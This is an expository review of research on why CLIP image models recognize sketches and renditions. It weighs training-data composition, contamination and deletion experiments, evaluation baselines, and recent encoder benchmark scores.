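First they took a vision transformer that had trained on the images alone with SimCLR. To give it the names of ImageNet's classes, they searched each title and description for those names. They kept an image only if they found exactly one class, which left 1.7 million labeled images, or 11.4% of the collection. The network then made a single training pass through these, with no text encoder involved. The result was nearly as good as CLIP with the same image encoder:

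| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels from text matches | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The labels were poor. One class had 280,351 images, another had only one, and 47 classes had none. A network trained on such labels without the SimCLR stage reached only 5.7% on ImageNet, so most of the benefit came from the images.

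This rules out the need for a language model or for full sentences. It doesn't rule out text altogether, since the labels came from the captions. It is also limited as an explanation of CLIP's success on drawings, because training on YFCC helps with drawings far less than training on other web images does. Shi, Carlini and colleagues trained CLIP models on up to 15 million images from either YFCC or LAION and measured their effective robustness on the same scale as that of ImageNet classifiers. The average advantages over the ImageNet classifiers, in points, were as follows:

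| Training images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| LAION | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Matching CLIP on YFCC therefore requires a lift of only a few points on drawings. Repeating the experiment on LAION would be a stricter test.

### More images, or different ones?

The LAION and YFCC models were trained with the same method on similar numbers of images, which leaves the images and their captions to explain why LAION's advantage is three to five times as large. Fang and colleagues had ruled out the number of images because, in earlier experiments by Taori and Miller and their colleagues, training on a random part of a dataset lowered a model's accuracy but left it on the same line.

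Adding many more training images of the wrong kind does little for renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labeled images in 21,000 classes, roughly ten times as many images as standard ImageNet. The error on renditions fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes fell by 0.9 points, which would normally bring at least as large a gain on renditions, so the extra images did not lift the model above the line.

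Pretraining on Instagram images, by contrast, more than halved the error on renditions. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, misclassified 57.5% of renditions when it was trained on ImageNet alone, but 24.2% when it was first pretrained on about a billion Instagram images with their hashtags and then trained on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has plenty of artistic renditions. They could not inspect the training images, so they could not tell whether renditions were new to this network.

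The Instagram collection is also about 70 times the size of ImageNet-21K, so these two results can't separate the effect of size from that of content. But the Instagram network shows that a 33-point gain on renditions is possible without most of what makes CLIP unusual. It has no text encoder, and it was trained with ordinary classification instead of a contrastive loss, using hashtags only as class labels. After a last stage of training on ImageNet's labels, it classified 75.8% of the renditions correctly.

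Nguyen and colleagues compared different kinds of images more directly. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six collections of 5 to 15 million images:

| Source | Where the images come from | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | |
| LAION | the wider web | renditions |
| Conceptual Captions | the wider web | renditions |
| Shutterstock | a stock image site | sketches and renditions |
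| RedCaps | Reddit, mostly photographs | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia | |

On ImageNetV2, models trained on any of the six sources followed the same line. On the other test sets, the lines differed by source, and no source was best on all of them. RedCaps, which consists mostly of photographs people took themselves, helped most on the photographs in ObjectNet, while Shutterstock helped most on sketches.

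Variety itself does not appear to make CLIP robust, since models trained on a mix of YFCC and LAION images were less robust to drawings than models trained on LAION alone. Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million images from each source, and the line for these models lay between the lines for the separate sources. Using all 30 million images gave the same intermediate line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly between the two single-source lines. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model also gave results on the same line as models trained on the mixture.

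"Diverse" is therefore a misleading name for the ingredient, although Fang and colleagues use it. The results fit better with the idea that the training images must resemble the test images, or at least make the same cues useful. Fang and colleagues' theoretical model implies the same, because its slope depends on the angle between the training and test directions.

Suppose someone uses a robust model to filter a new collection, keeping an image more often when that model rates its content and label as a good match. Under the same theoretical model as before, Nguyen and colleagues prove that training on the filtered collection gives a steeper line than training on the unfiltered one, though no steeper than the filtering model's own. LAION's creators similarly used CLIP to discard images that didn't match their captions. It is uncertain whether the theorem explains LAION's success, because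 it assumes that CLIP was more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered collection would have been, and no one had tested that.

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models further trained on ImageNet, and 127 other networks on ImageNet photographs annotated for properties such as unusual pose, color or shape. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend, while those trained on OpenAI's original collection followed another. The LAION models were better on unusual shapes, and the OpenAI models were better on unusual poses and backgrounds. Because the test images were photographs, these results support the point about dataset size only indirectly, but they cover a 25-fold range in the number of training images.

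The size of the pretraining dataset may still matter for models that are later fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a second dataset. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* describes networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labeled images. Networks pretrained on more JFT images rose higher above the line while training on CIFAR-10, until the benefit leveled off. The shifted test set was a new collection of small photographs, and no one seems to have run the same experiment with drawings.

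### What ImageNet's labels take away

OpenAI's *CLIP*, published with the model, offers another explanation. It compares an ImageNet-trained network to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only the questions from past years. Zero-shot CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet score should be a more reliable guide to its performance elsewhere.

Radford and colleagues tested this by keeping CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet's labeled photographs. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 2.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch. They wrote that in this fully supervised setting the benefit in effective robustness was "almost entirely gone".

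That description is for the average over seven test sets. The picture changes when the sets are separated. The next table compares both versions of CLIP with the formula of Recht and colleagues for ImageNetV2 and with the probit lines for sketches and renditions:

| Points above the line | Zero-shot | With ImageNet's labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6 | 1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35 | 25 |
| ImageNet-R | 51 | 39 |

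The new accuracy of 85.4% is slightly beyond the range of the six networks used to fit the last two lines, so the values are rough, and the mismatch in classes makes those for ImageNet-R rougher still. But on sketches, roughly 70% of the advantage survives. It shrinks by 10 points, mostly because CLIP is now better at photographs, which raises the sketch accuracy that the line predicts by 7 points. Actual sketch accuracy falls by less than 3 points.

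The exam analogy fits ImageNetV2 well, since nearly all of CLIP's advantage there disappears after training on ImageNet's labels. For drawings, the analogy can explain less than a third of the advantage. CLIP's ability to recognize drawings is mostly in its image encoder, and training on ImageNet's labels doesn't erase it.

A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with only 16 labeled photographs per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but had lower average accuracy on the shifted sets. Both used the same image encoder, so the difference must come from how the final classifier weighted the features. Training on labeled photographs presumably leads the classifier to give more weight to texture, which helps on photographs but not on sketches.

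*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* tracked this process step by step, mostly in ordinary image classifiers pretrained on JFT without any language. As these networks trained on ImageNet, their effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined while their accuracy on ordinary and shifted images kept rising. By the end, their effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at any stage.

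The researchers also tested a JFT network without training it on ImageNet, by matching JFT's classes to similar ImageNet ones. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was the same. Being zero-shot was apparently enough to produce CLIP's lift on new photographs, without captions or a contrastive loss. But CLIP's lift on ImageNetV2 is only about 6 points, so this doesn't explain its much larger lift on drawings.

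The same study tests Mania and Sra's suspicion that CLIP leaves the line because it makes different mistakes from other networks. Every standard network in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs. A JFT network at its peak got about 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%, so their mistakes do differ from those of standard networks. But CLIP's mistakes remained unusual after it was fitted to ImageNet's labels, when its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was close to zero. A network that makes unusual mistakes can therefore leave the line, but won't necessarily do so.

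None of the remedies the researchers tried kept both effective robustness and accuracy high. One was to keep showing the network images from its earlier training. A ResNet-18 that moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 this way still got 63% on ImageNet, compared with 39% without them, but its effective robustness was no better. Retaining more ImageNet accuracy evidently did not preserve the network's earlier balance of cues.

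Tu and colleagues measured that balance with cue-conflict images. Zero-shot CLIP models chose the shape more often than the other groups of networks, whether their image encoder was convolutional or a transformer. Further training on ImageNet reduced this preference to about the level of other networks pretrained on large collections. Image resolution during this training also had an effect. One large model trained further at 224 pixels had a shape bias of 0.51 and got 32% on Stylized-ImageNet. At 336 pixels, its shape bias was 0.42 and it got 28%, with slightly higher accuracy on photographs. Larger images contain finer detail, which may make texture more useful.

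Tu and colleagues suggest that CLIP prefers shape because it learns to match images with text. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet-Captions, matching images with text brought no advantage on drawings, which gives some reason to doubt this. But they didn't measure shape bias, and the previous section described several networks whose shape bias and accuracy on drawings didn't change together.

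### Robust by construction?

All the comparisons so far put ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis. Shi, Carlini and colleagues object that this favors models trained on other data. Training on ImageNet gives a classifier an advantage on ImageNet's validation photographs that CLIP lacks, so CLIP's ImageNet accuracy understates its general ability and makes it look robust.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose accuracy on a new set of photographs depends equally on accuracy on ImageNet and on held-out web images:

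$$\text{logit}(\text{new}) = 0.5\,\text{logit}(\text{ImageNet}) + 0.5\,\text{logit}(\text{web}) - 0.5.$$

| Model | ImageNet | Web images | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on web images | 60% | 80% | 60% |

The web model looks more robust when ImageNet accuracy is the baseline, because it reaches the same 60% from a lower start. The comparison reverses when accuracy on web images is the baseline, because the ImageNet model then starts lower, so neither model has a real advantage.

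Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models trained on YFCC were generally above the ImageNet classifiers when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, and mostly below them when accuracy on held-out YFCC images was. They therefore use both. They made a test set from each web collection by searching the captions for class names, with 50 images per class for 451 classes in YFCC and 408 in LAION. Instead of a line, they fit a plane:

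$$\text{logit}(\text{shifted}) = w_1\,\text{logit}(\text{ImageNet}) + w_2\,\text{logit}(\text{web}) + b.$$

Effective robustness is then a model's height above the plane. The fit includes models trained on ImageNet, on the web collection, and on mixtures of the two, so neither kind of training data serves as the standard for the other.

As the much higher R² values given earlier suggest, the plane accounts for most of what the line could not. The clearest case is a CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION images, which Shi and colleagues downloaded and did not use in the fit:

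| Test set | Points above the line | Points above the plane |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ObjectNet | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.9 | −1.3 |

The advantage disappears on sketches, and less than a fifth of it remains on renditions. For the CLIP models that Shi and colleagues trained on LAION themselves, the remaining advantage was −0.7 points on renditions and −1.1 points on sketches. They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

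CLIP's success on drawings is still real, since a model that recognizes 60% of the sketches is more useful for sketches than one that recognizes 25%, whatever the baseline. But judged by the plane, CLIP's way of training gets nothing extra out of its images. A model with its accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION would be expected to do about this well on sketches. Fang and colleagues also attribute the gain to the data, although the two groups describe their conclusions in opposite terms.

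Some models are well above the plane. Shi and colleagues trained several LAION models further on ImageNet, then averaged each model's weights from before and after this training, a method called WiSE-FT. The averaged models were 7.4 points above the plane on renditions and 10.2 on sketches. Without averaging, the further-trained models were 2.3 points above it on renditions and 7.5 on sketches. By this measure, further training on ImageNet seems to raise robustness on sketches, the opposite of what the single line shows. Perhaps the training lowers accuracy on LAION images, and therefore the accuracy the plane predicts on sketches, faster than it lowers actual accuracy on sketches. Shi and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as the training data of a model with averaged weights.

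The method also requires held-out images from each model's training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the method can't be used to recalculate the 35 and 51 points in Radford and colleagues' comparison, and the LAION models have to substitute for the original CLIP.

A more serious problem is that the web test set itself contains drawings. Shi and colleagues assume that ImageNet photographs and LAION images are fairly similar, and that both are far from sketches. But LAION comes from the open web, where drawings, logos and cartoons are common, and searching its captions for "strawberry" will find some of them. Accuracy on held-out LAION images therefore partly measures how well a model recognizes drawings. Holding that accuracy constant would hide much of CLIP's advantage on sketches even if the advantage were entirely real.

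## Does CLIP generalize to drawings, or had it already seen them?

Unlike ImageNet, the web datasets used to train CLIP models contain many drawings. CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R may therefore result from training on drawings, and may give little evidence of how well it would recognize them if trained only on photographs.

Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. *Sample contamination* means the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images. *Domain contamination* means they contain images in the test set's style, whatever those images depict. If a test set includes a pencil drawing of a lighthouse, a cropped copy of that drawing in the training data is sample contamination, and a pencil drawing of a teapot is domain contamination.

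Two teams with some members in common tested these possibilities. Both used LAION because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. The first team found that near-copies explain little of CLIP's success. The second found that the first team's filtering had left most of the drawings in the data, and that removing them nearly halves CLIP's accuracy on renditions.

### Deleting the closest images

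In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) thinned out duplicates and very similar pictures in LAION-400M, leaving about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on this smaller collection, LAION-200M, scored 48.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 49.4% for one trained on the full collection.

To measure how alike two pictures are, they used the image encoder of an existing CLIP model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. The similarity s of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and it is high when the pictures share both content and style. The nearest-neighbor similarity of a test picture t to a training set D is its similarity to the closest picture in that set:

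$$s(t, D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t, x).$$

Only 1,553 of the 50,889 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) had a near-copy in LAION-400M, compared with 18 that had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in its training data, but 35% of those without any similar picture there. Even if removing the copies lowered accuracy on the duplicated sketches from 69% to 35%, accuracy on the whole set would fall by only about one point.

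A typical drawing of a cat probably has more lookalikes on the web and is also easier to recognize, so the gap between 69% and 35% doesn't prove that similar training images help. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION and retrained CLIP each time. Deleting the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on it far more than deleting images at random, while deleting the most distant ones did little harm. Deleting the closest images didn't consistently hurt accuracy on two collections of digits, and in several cases improved it, so their value seems specific to pictures like those in ImageNet's test sets, rather than a result of their being the best images in LAION.

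The main experiment was more selective. For each test sketch tᵢ, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and used that similarity as a limit. They deleted a LAION image x if it exceeded the limit for any sketch:

$$s(t_i, x) > s(t_i, \text{ImageNet}) \quad \text{for some } i.$$

Suppose a sketch of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet image. The researchers would delete LAION images with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to that sketch, and keep one with 0.5 unless it was too close to another sketch. After the deletions, no test sketch had a closer neighbor in LAION than in ImageNet. The researchers also added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION, with captions such as "a photo of a lighthouse", so that each sketch's closest neighbor was equally close in both datasets.

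They then trained CLIP from scratch on each version:

| Images deleted | Number | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

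Deleting 8.3 million images, about 4% of the collection, lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the ImageNet trend line predicts roughly 14% on sketches for a model with 68.34% on ImageNet, so the retrained model was still about 30 points above the prediction. That prediction looks too low, because the line fitted earlier to six ImageNet networks gives 21%, and ResNet-18, which is about as accurate on ImageNet, scored 19.7% on sketches. But even with the 21% prediction, the deletions only reduced CLIP's advantage from 29 points to 24.

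Near-copies and very close lookalikes therefore can't be the main reason for CLIP's success. But the rule limits only how close the closest training image may be to a test sketch, not how many images may come nearly that close. After the deletions, LAION still had 8.9 million images within 10% of the limit for at least one test sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. So it doesn't follow that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalize better, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues inferred.

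The rule also leaves a pencil drawing of a teapot in the training data if no test sketch looks much like it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether CLIP could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize sketches of dogs. They wrote that removing every sketch would require a nearly perfect style classifier, and that it was unclear how such a classifier should treat tattoos or a small sketch on an object in a photograph.

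### Deleting the renditions

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* introduced such a classifier the following year. One annotator labeled 19,000 random LAION images, using a rule about texture to settle most of the doubtful cases and marking the rest as ambiguous. The classifier was trained on 13,000 of these images.

The team used two classifiers built on CLIP, one to find natural images and the other to find renditions. The team raised each classifier's confidence threshold until 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set had the right label. At those thresholds, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation set.

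Applying the classifiers to LAION-200M produced two new training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The other 127 million images are in neither set because they are mixed or because the classifiers weren't confident enough to place them.

The team also applied the classifiers to the collection that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had pruned for all six test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, compared with 7.9% before the pruning. About 12 million of the 16 million clear renditions remained, so most of the domain contamination was still present even though the pruning had removed most of the sample contamination.

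The next step was to train CLIP without renditions. The table compares four training sets of 57 million images each, using the original test sets. Accuracy on photographs is an average over five test sets, and accuracy on renditions is an average over seven:

| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| LAION-Natural, 13 million images swapped for renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
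| LAION-Natural, 16 million images swapped for renditions | 36.92% | 41.46% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.62% | 40.66% |

The model trained on LAION-Natural is almost as good as the others on photographs but gets only about half as many renditions right.

The swap is the most informative comparison because LAION-Natural differs from a random sample in more than its lack of renditions. It also lacks ambiguous images, which make up 25% to 64% of the random sample, depending on how strict the classifiers are. Some of these mix photographs and drawings, such as a photograph with a large cartoon pasted into it, and could help a model connect the two. The filter also keeps only the photographs that look most like photographs. Any of these differences might have caused the drop from 40.66% to 21.98%.

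The swapped sets avoid this problem because they are the same size, come from the same strict filtering, and contain no ambiguous images apart from a few filtering errors. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions brought accuracy on renditions back to 40.48%, so renditions alone can make up the whole loss.

The two kinds of image may also differ in which objects they depict, which the team didn't control. If LAION's renditions show the tested classes more often than its photographs do, some of the 18.5-point gain would come from the objects and not the style. But more examples of those classes would probably have helped on photographs too, where accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, so this seems unlikely to explain most of the gain.

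These results also explain why the earlier pruning had so little effect. It left about 12 million clear renditions in the collection, nearly as many as the 13 million that raised accuracy from 22% to 40% in the swap. The pruned collection was more than three times as large as the one in the swap, so renditions were a smaller share of it, but the random sample, in which only 8% to 14% of images were renditions, shows that a small share can be enough.

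### Back to the ImageNet line?

When CLIP is trained without renditions, it loses most of its robustness advantage over networks trained on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* plots accuracy on shifted test sets against ImageNet accuracy for models trained on different datasets. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the models trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, had the lowest effective robustness of all the LAION models. They were much closer to the line for ImageNet-trained models than the models trained on renditions were.

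LAION-Natural has 44 times as many images as ImageNet's training set, with captions from all over the web. Variety among photographs evidently isn't enough to give CLIP most of its advantage on drawings. This narrows Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training distribution is responsible, since the images that aren't photographs matter most for drawings.

The abstract goes further and calls CLIP's ability to generalize an "illusion". That is too strong if it means that nothing learned from photographs carries over to renditions. Even on the test sets cleaned of stray photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural got 17.8% right, while guessing would have scored well under 1%. The body of the paper more accurately calls this slight generalization.

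ImageNet also contains a few renditions, which could have raised the line used as the standard. Based on the classifiers' labels, they make up between 0.4% and 1.2% of its training images, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 pictures. To check whether they matter, the team trained ResNet-50s on a filtered version of ImageNet and on random samples of the same size from the unfiltered version. The two groups of models did not differ significantly on any test set.

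LAION-Natural also contains some images that aren't natural. At 98% precision, there would be about 1.1 million of them among its 57 million images, almost as many as in all of ImageNet. Most are presumably borderline cases, but some will be real drawings, so a model that had seen no renditions at all might score somewhat below 21.98%.

### How many renditions does it take?

The same team varied the mix of natural images and renditions in two ways. In one experiment, they kept the training set the same size and changed the proportions. They looked for the mix that performed best overall, weighting accuracy on photographs and renditions equally.

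The paper contradicts itself about the best ratio of renditions to natural images. The main text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1, which means at least as many natural images as renditions. A figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1, which would favor renditions instead. Both passages describe the range as consistent across sizes.

The main text is almost certainly right, because LAION-Rendition has only 16 million images. A set of 57 million with at least as many renditions as natural images would need more than 28 million renditions. Renditions can make up at most 28% of a set that size, a ratio of about 1:2.6 to natural images, which falls within the range in the main text.

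The shortage of renditions also leaves the best ratio of renditions to photographs uncertain for large training sets. In a training set of 57 million images, increasing the number of renditions from 13 to 16 million raised accuracy on renditions by 1.0 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.4 points. Average accuracy was still rising when no more renditions were available.

In the other experiment, the team kept the number of natural images fixed and added more and more renditions. The more natural images a model started with, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Adding natural images alone also improved accuracy on renditions, but a few renditions helped more than a far larger number of natural images. Adding renditions slightly improved accuracy on photographs, though the gains quickly diminished.

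The two kinds of image therefore seem to complement each other. A plausible reason is that a model can learn what a lighthouse looks like mostly from photographs and needs drawings mainly to learn how drawn objects differ from photographed ones, in which case the drawings wouldn't need to show lighthouses.

### Sketches of dogs, or any sketches?

Saying CLIP has "seen" sketches of dogs could mean that its training data included sketches of dogs, sketches of other things, or only related styles such as clipart. LAION-Natural excludes all three at once, so the results above don't show how much each one matters.

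Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, used much smaller training sets to separate generalization from prior exposure to drawings. They studied two kinds of generalization. *Domain generalization* means recognizing objects in a style entirely absent from training. *Compositional generalization* means recognizing a new combination of a known style and a known object, such as a sketch of a dog after training on sketches of cats and photographs of both animals.

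The researchers took mostly natural images with captions, in the main experiment from Fang and colleagues' ImageNet-Captions, and added images from DomainNet. They divided DomainNet's classes into two groups and tested every model on the same sketches, all from the second group. The training sets were of comparable size but differed in which styles and classes they included:

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
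|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the first group of classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

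The best result is about 25 points above the lowest starting point, 19.5%. Clipart, infographics, paintings and quickdraw account for 10.6 of those points, without any images from the sketch domain. Sketches of unrelated objects add another 6.8. Only the last 7.4 points, or 30% of the gain, required sketches of the tested classes.

That last step may overstate how much seeing the right objects matters. The training sketches that include the tested classes come from DomainNet, as do the test sketches, while those of unrelated objects come from ImageNet-Sketch. Some of the 7.4 points could therefore come from a closer match in drawing style or in how the pictures were collected.

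The model that scored 30.1% had trained on Quickdraw's crude line drawings, which gave it some practice with lines on a white background, so the test style wasn't entirely new to it. The 19.5% for a model trained on natural images may also be slightly too high, because the researchers added DomainNet's "real" images to the natural ones, and these include thousands of renditions.

### When seeing some sketches makes things worse

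The most surprising result in the table is that adding sketches of the first group of classes didn't help. With the four other styles present, it lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns a shortcut. If its only training sketches show cats, the sketchy style itself becomes evidence for "cat", and the model labels a sketched dog as a cat. The shortcut would do no harm if the training sketches had shown only teapots and "teapot" weren't among the possible answers.

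This is why the researchers also tried sketches of classes outside DomainNet, which were never possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points without the other styles and by 8.8 with them. The new sketches also came from a different source, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is in the direction it predicts.

A model can fail on a familiar object in a familiar style if it never saw the two together in training. One model was trained on quickdraw doodles of some classes and on pictures of the other classes in every style except quickdraw. It got 50.7% right on new quickdraw pictures of the classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% on quickdraw pictures of the other classes.

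The captions were one possible cause, because half of them named the style. A model could match such a caption by recognizing that the picture was a doodle, and represent doodles separately from other pictures. Removing the style names brought the encoder's final representations of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell further, to 0.7%.

Kempf and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity for different pictures of the same object. In the middle layers, the activity for a doodle was less similar to the activity for other pictures than theirs was to each other. The neurons that contributed most to the network's answer also overlapped less between doodles and other pictures. The network may process doodles along a partly separate route that learns only the classes it is trained on. These measurements fit that explanation but don't prove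 it, because the weak overlap could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

### Recombining what CLIP has seen

These experiments suggest that CLIP also did so well after LAION was pruned because it could combine objects it had learned from photographs with a style it had learned from other drawings. Kempf and colleagues compare the pruned collection to their training set with many styles and sketches of unrelated objects, which allowed the same combination. The model trained on their set reached 36.9%, or 83% of the best score, and the model trained on pruned LAION kept 89% of its accuracy on sketches.

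The comparison is loose, as Kempf and colleagues partly acknowledge. The pruning rule removes individual images that are too similar to a test sketch, so a sketch of a dog in an unusual pose or drawing style could remain in the training data. CLIP might therefore have needed less recombination than the comparison implies.

Evidence from another task shows that CLIP can recombine familiar objects at a large scale. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected pictures with combinations of objects that never occurred together in the training data. They accurately predicted CLIP's performance on these pictures from how often each object had appeared separately. But they only combined objects with other objects, whereas a style affects every part of a picture. The quickdraw result suggests that combining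 an object with a style can be much harder.

Fang and colleagues had left open whether captions help when the training images include several styles. In the DomainNet experiments, Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same kinds of mixtures. Adding styles made these classifiers more robust too, but CLIP was consistently better. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP's richer captions explain the difference. Language may therefore matter more when the training images include drawings, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from that of other differences between the two kinds of training.

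### How much of the advantage came from renditions?

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model on data without renditions. The LAION results allow a rough estimate of how much of the model's lead over ResNet-101 would remain, but the estimate depends on assumptions about larger models.

At 57 million images, removing renditions (and ambiguous images) cut average accuracy on renditions from 40.66% to 21.98%. One way to extend this to the larger model is to assume that it would keep the same proportion of its accuracy, 54%. Another is to assume that it would lose the same distance on the probit scale, about 0.54 units:

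| | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, as measured | 60.2% | 88.9% |
| Without renditions, if it keeps the same proportion | 33% | 48% |
| Without renditions, if it loses the same probit distance | 39% | 75% |
| ResNet-101 | 25.2% | 37.7% |

Renditions in the training data would account for about 80% of CLIP's advantage on sketches under the first assumption and 60% under the second. On ImageNet-R, they would account for 80% under the first and about 27% under the second. So most of the advantage on sketches probably comes from training on renditions, but the share for ImageNet-R is very uncertain.

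Some evidence supports the first assumption. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, and the proportion stayed about the same. But the proportion can't stay fixed up to the highest accuracies, because then a model that scored 100% on renditions could score only 54% without having trained on them. The estimates also apply an average over seven test sets to two particular sets, and training on renditions may matter more for some sets than for others.

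Both LAION studies trained only ViT-B/32, a relatively small vision transformer, so it is also uncertain whether their findings hold for larger models. The authors expect them to hold for other architectures, since earlier work found that architecture and training objective had little influence on effective robustness. Kempf and colleagues' results offer some support. They were consistent across three image encoders, two versions of the contrastive loss and three collections of natural images, but the largest collection had only about 10 million images.

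*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that if web-trained models have already seen most styles, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R no longer test whether they can handle an unfamiliar one. It calls for harder tests that come closer to using data CLIP hasn't seen. It also proposes fine-tuning CLIP to be more sensitive to style while keeping style separate from its choice of class. This is nearly the opposite of the older approach of training a network to ignore style. The new method resembles what the quickdraw model failed to do, which was to recognize that a picture is a doodle without letting that determine the class.

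The texture rule also limits what the LAION experiments can show about why renditions help, because it excludes from LAION-Natural the images whose texture is a poor guide to the object. Training on renditions may teach CLIP the conventions of drawing, such as using a thin dark line for the edge of a surface. Or it may only teach CLIP to recognize objects without relying on texture, in which case other images with unreliable texture might work as well. Xu and colleagues used random filters to make AlexNet better at recognizing sketches without showing it any drawings, so at least one network can improve in this second way. Nobody has measured how much of CLIP's gain this could explain.

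## How do the newest models compare with people on drawings and silhouettes?

The best CLIP model of 2021 recognized 88.9% of ImageNet-R pictures and 60.2% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures. The best recent image encoders recognize about 96% and 77%. These accuracies don't measure whether the models recognize drawings the way people do, because a model and a person can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures.

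### Scores in late 2026

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, compared their own models with the strongest earlier ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, report scores for a newer encoder that uses only part of its network for any given image. All the models in this table learned from images paired with text, and all the scores are zero-shot:

| Model | Parameters in image encoder | Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
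|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa (2022) | 1.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 86.3% | 96.5% | 77.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 17.5 billion | 2 billion | 83.8% | 95.7% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP 2, small | 0.1 billion | 10 billion | 78.2% | 91.7% | 68.9% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 5.4 billion | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% |
| MoE-ViE, largest | 3.5 billion, 1.1 billion in use | 3.5 billion | 85.1% | 96.2% | – |

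The accuracy gap between photographs and sketches has become small. ResNet-101 scored 51 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet, and the original CLIP scored 16 points lower. The largest SigLIP 2 model scores less than 8 points lower.

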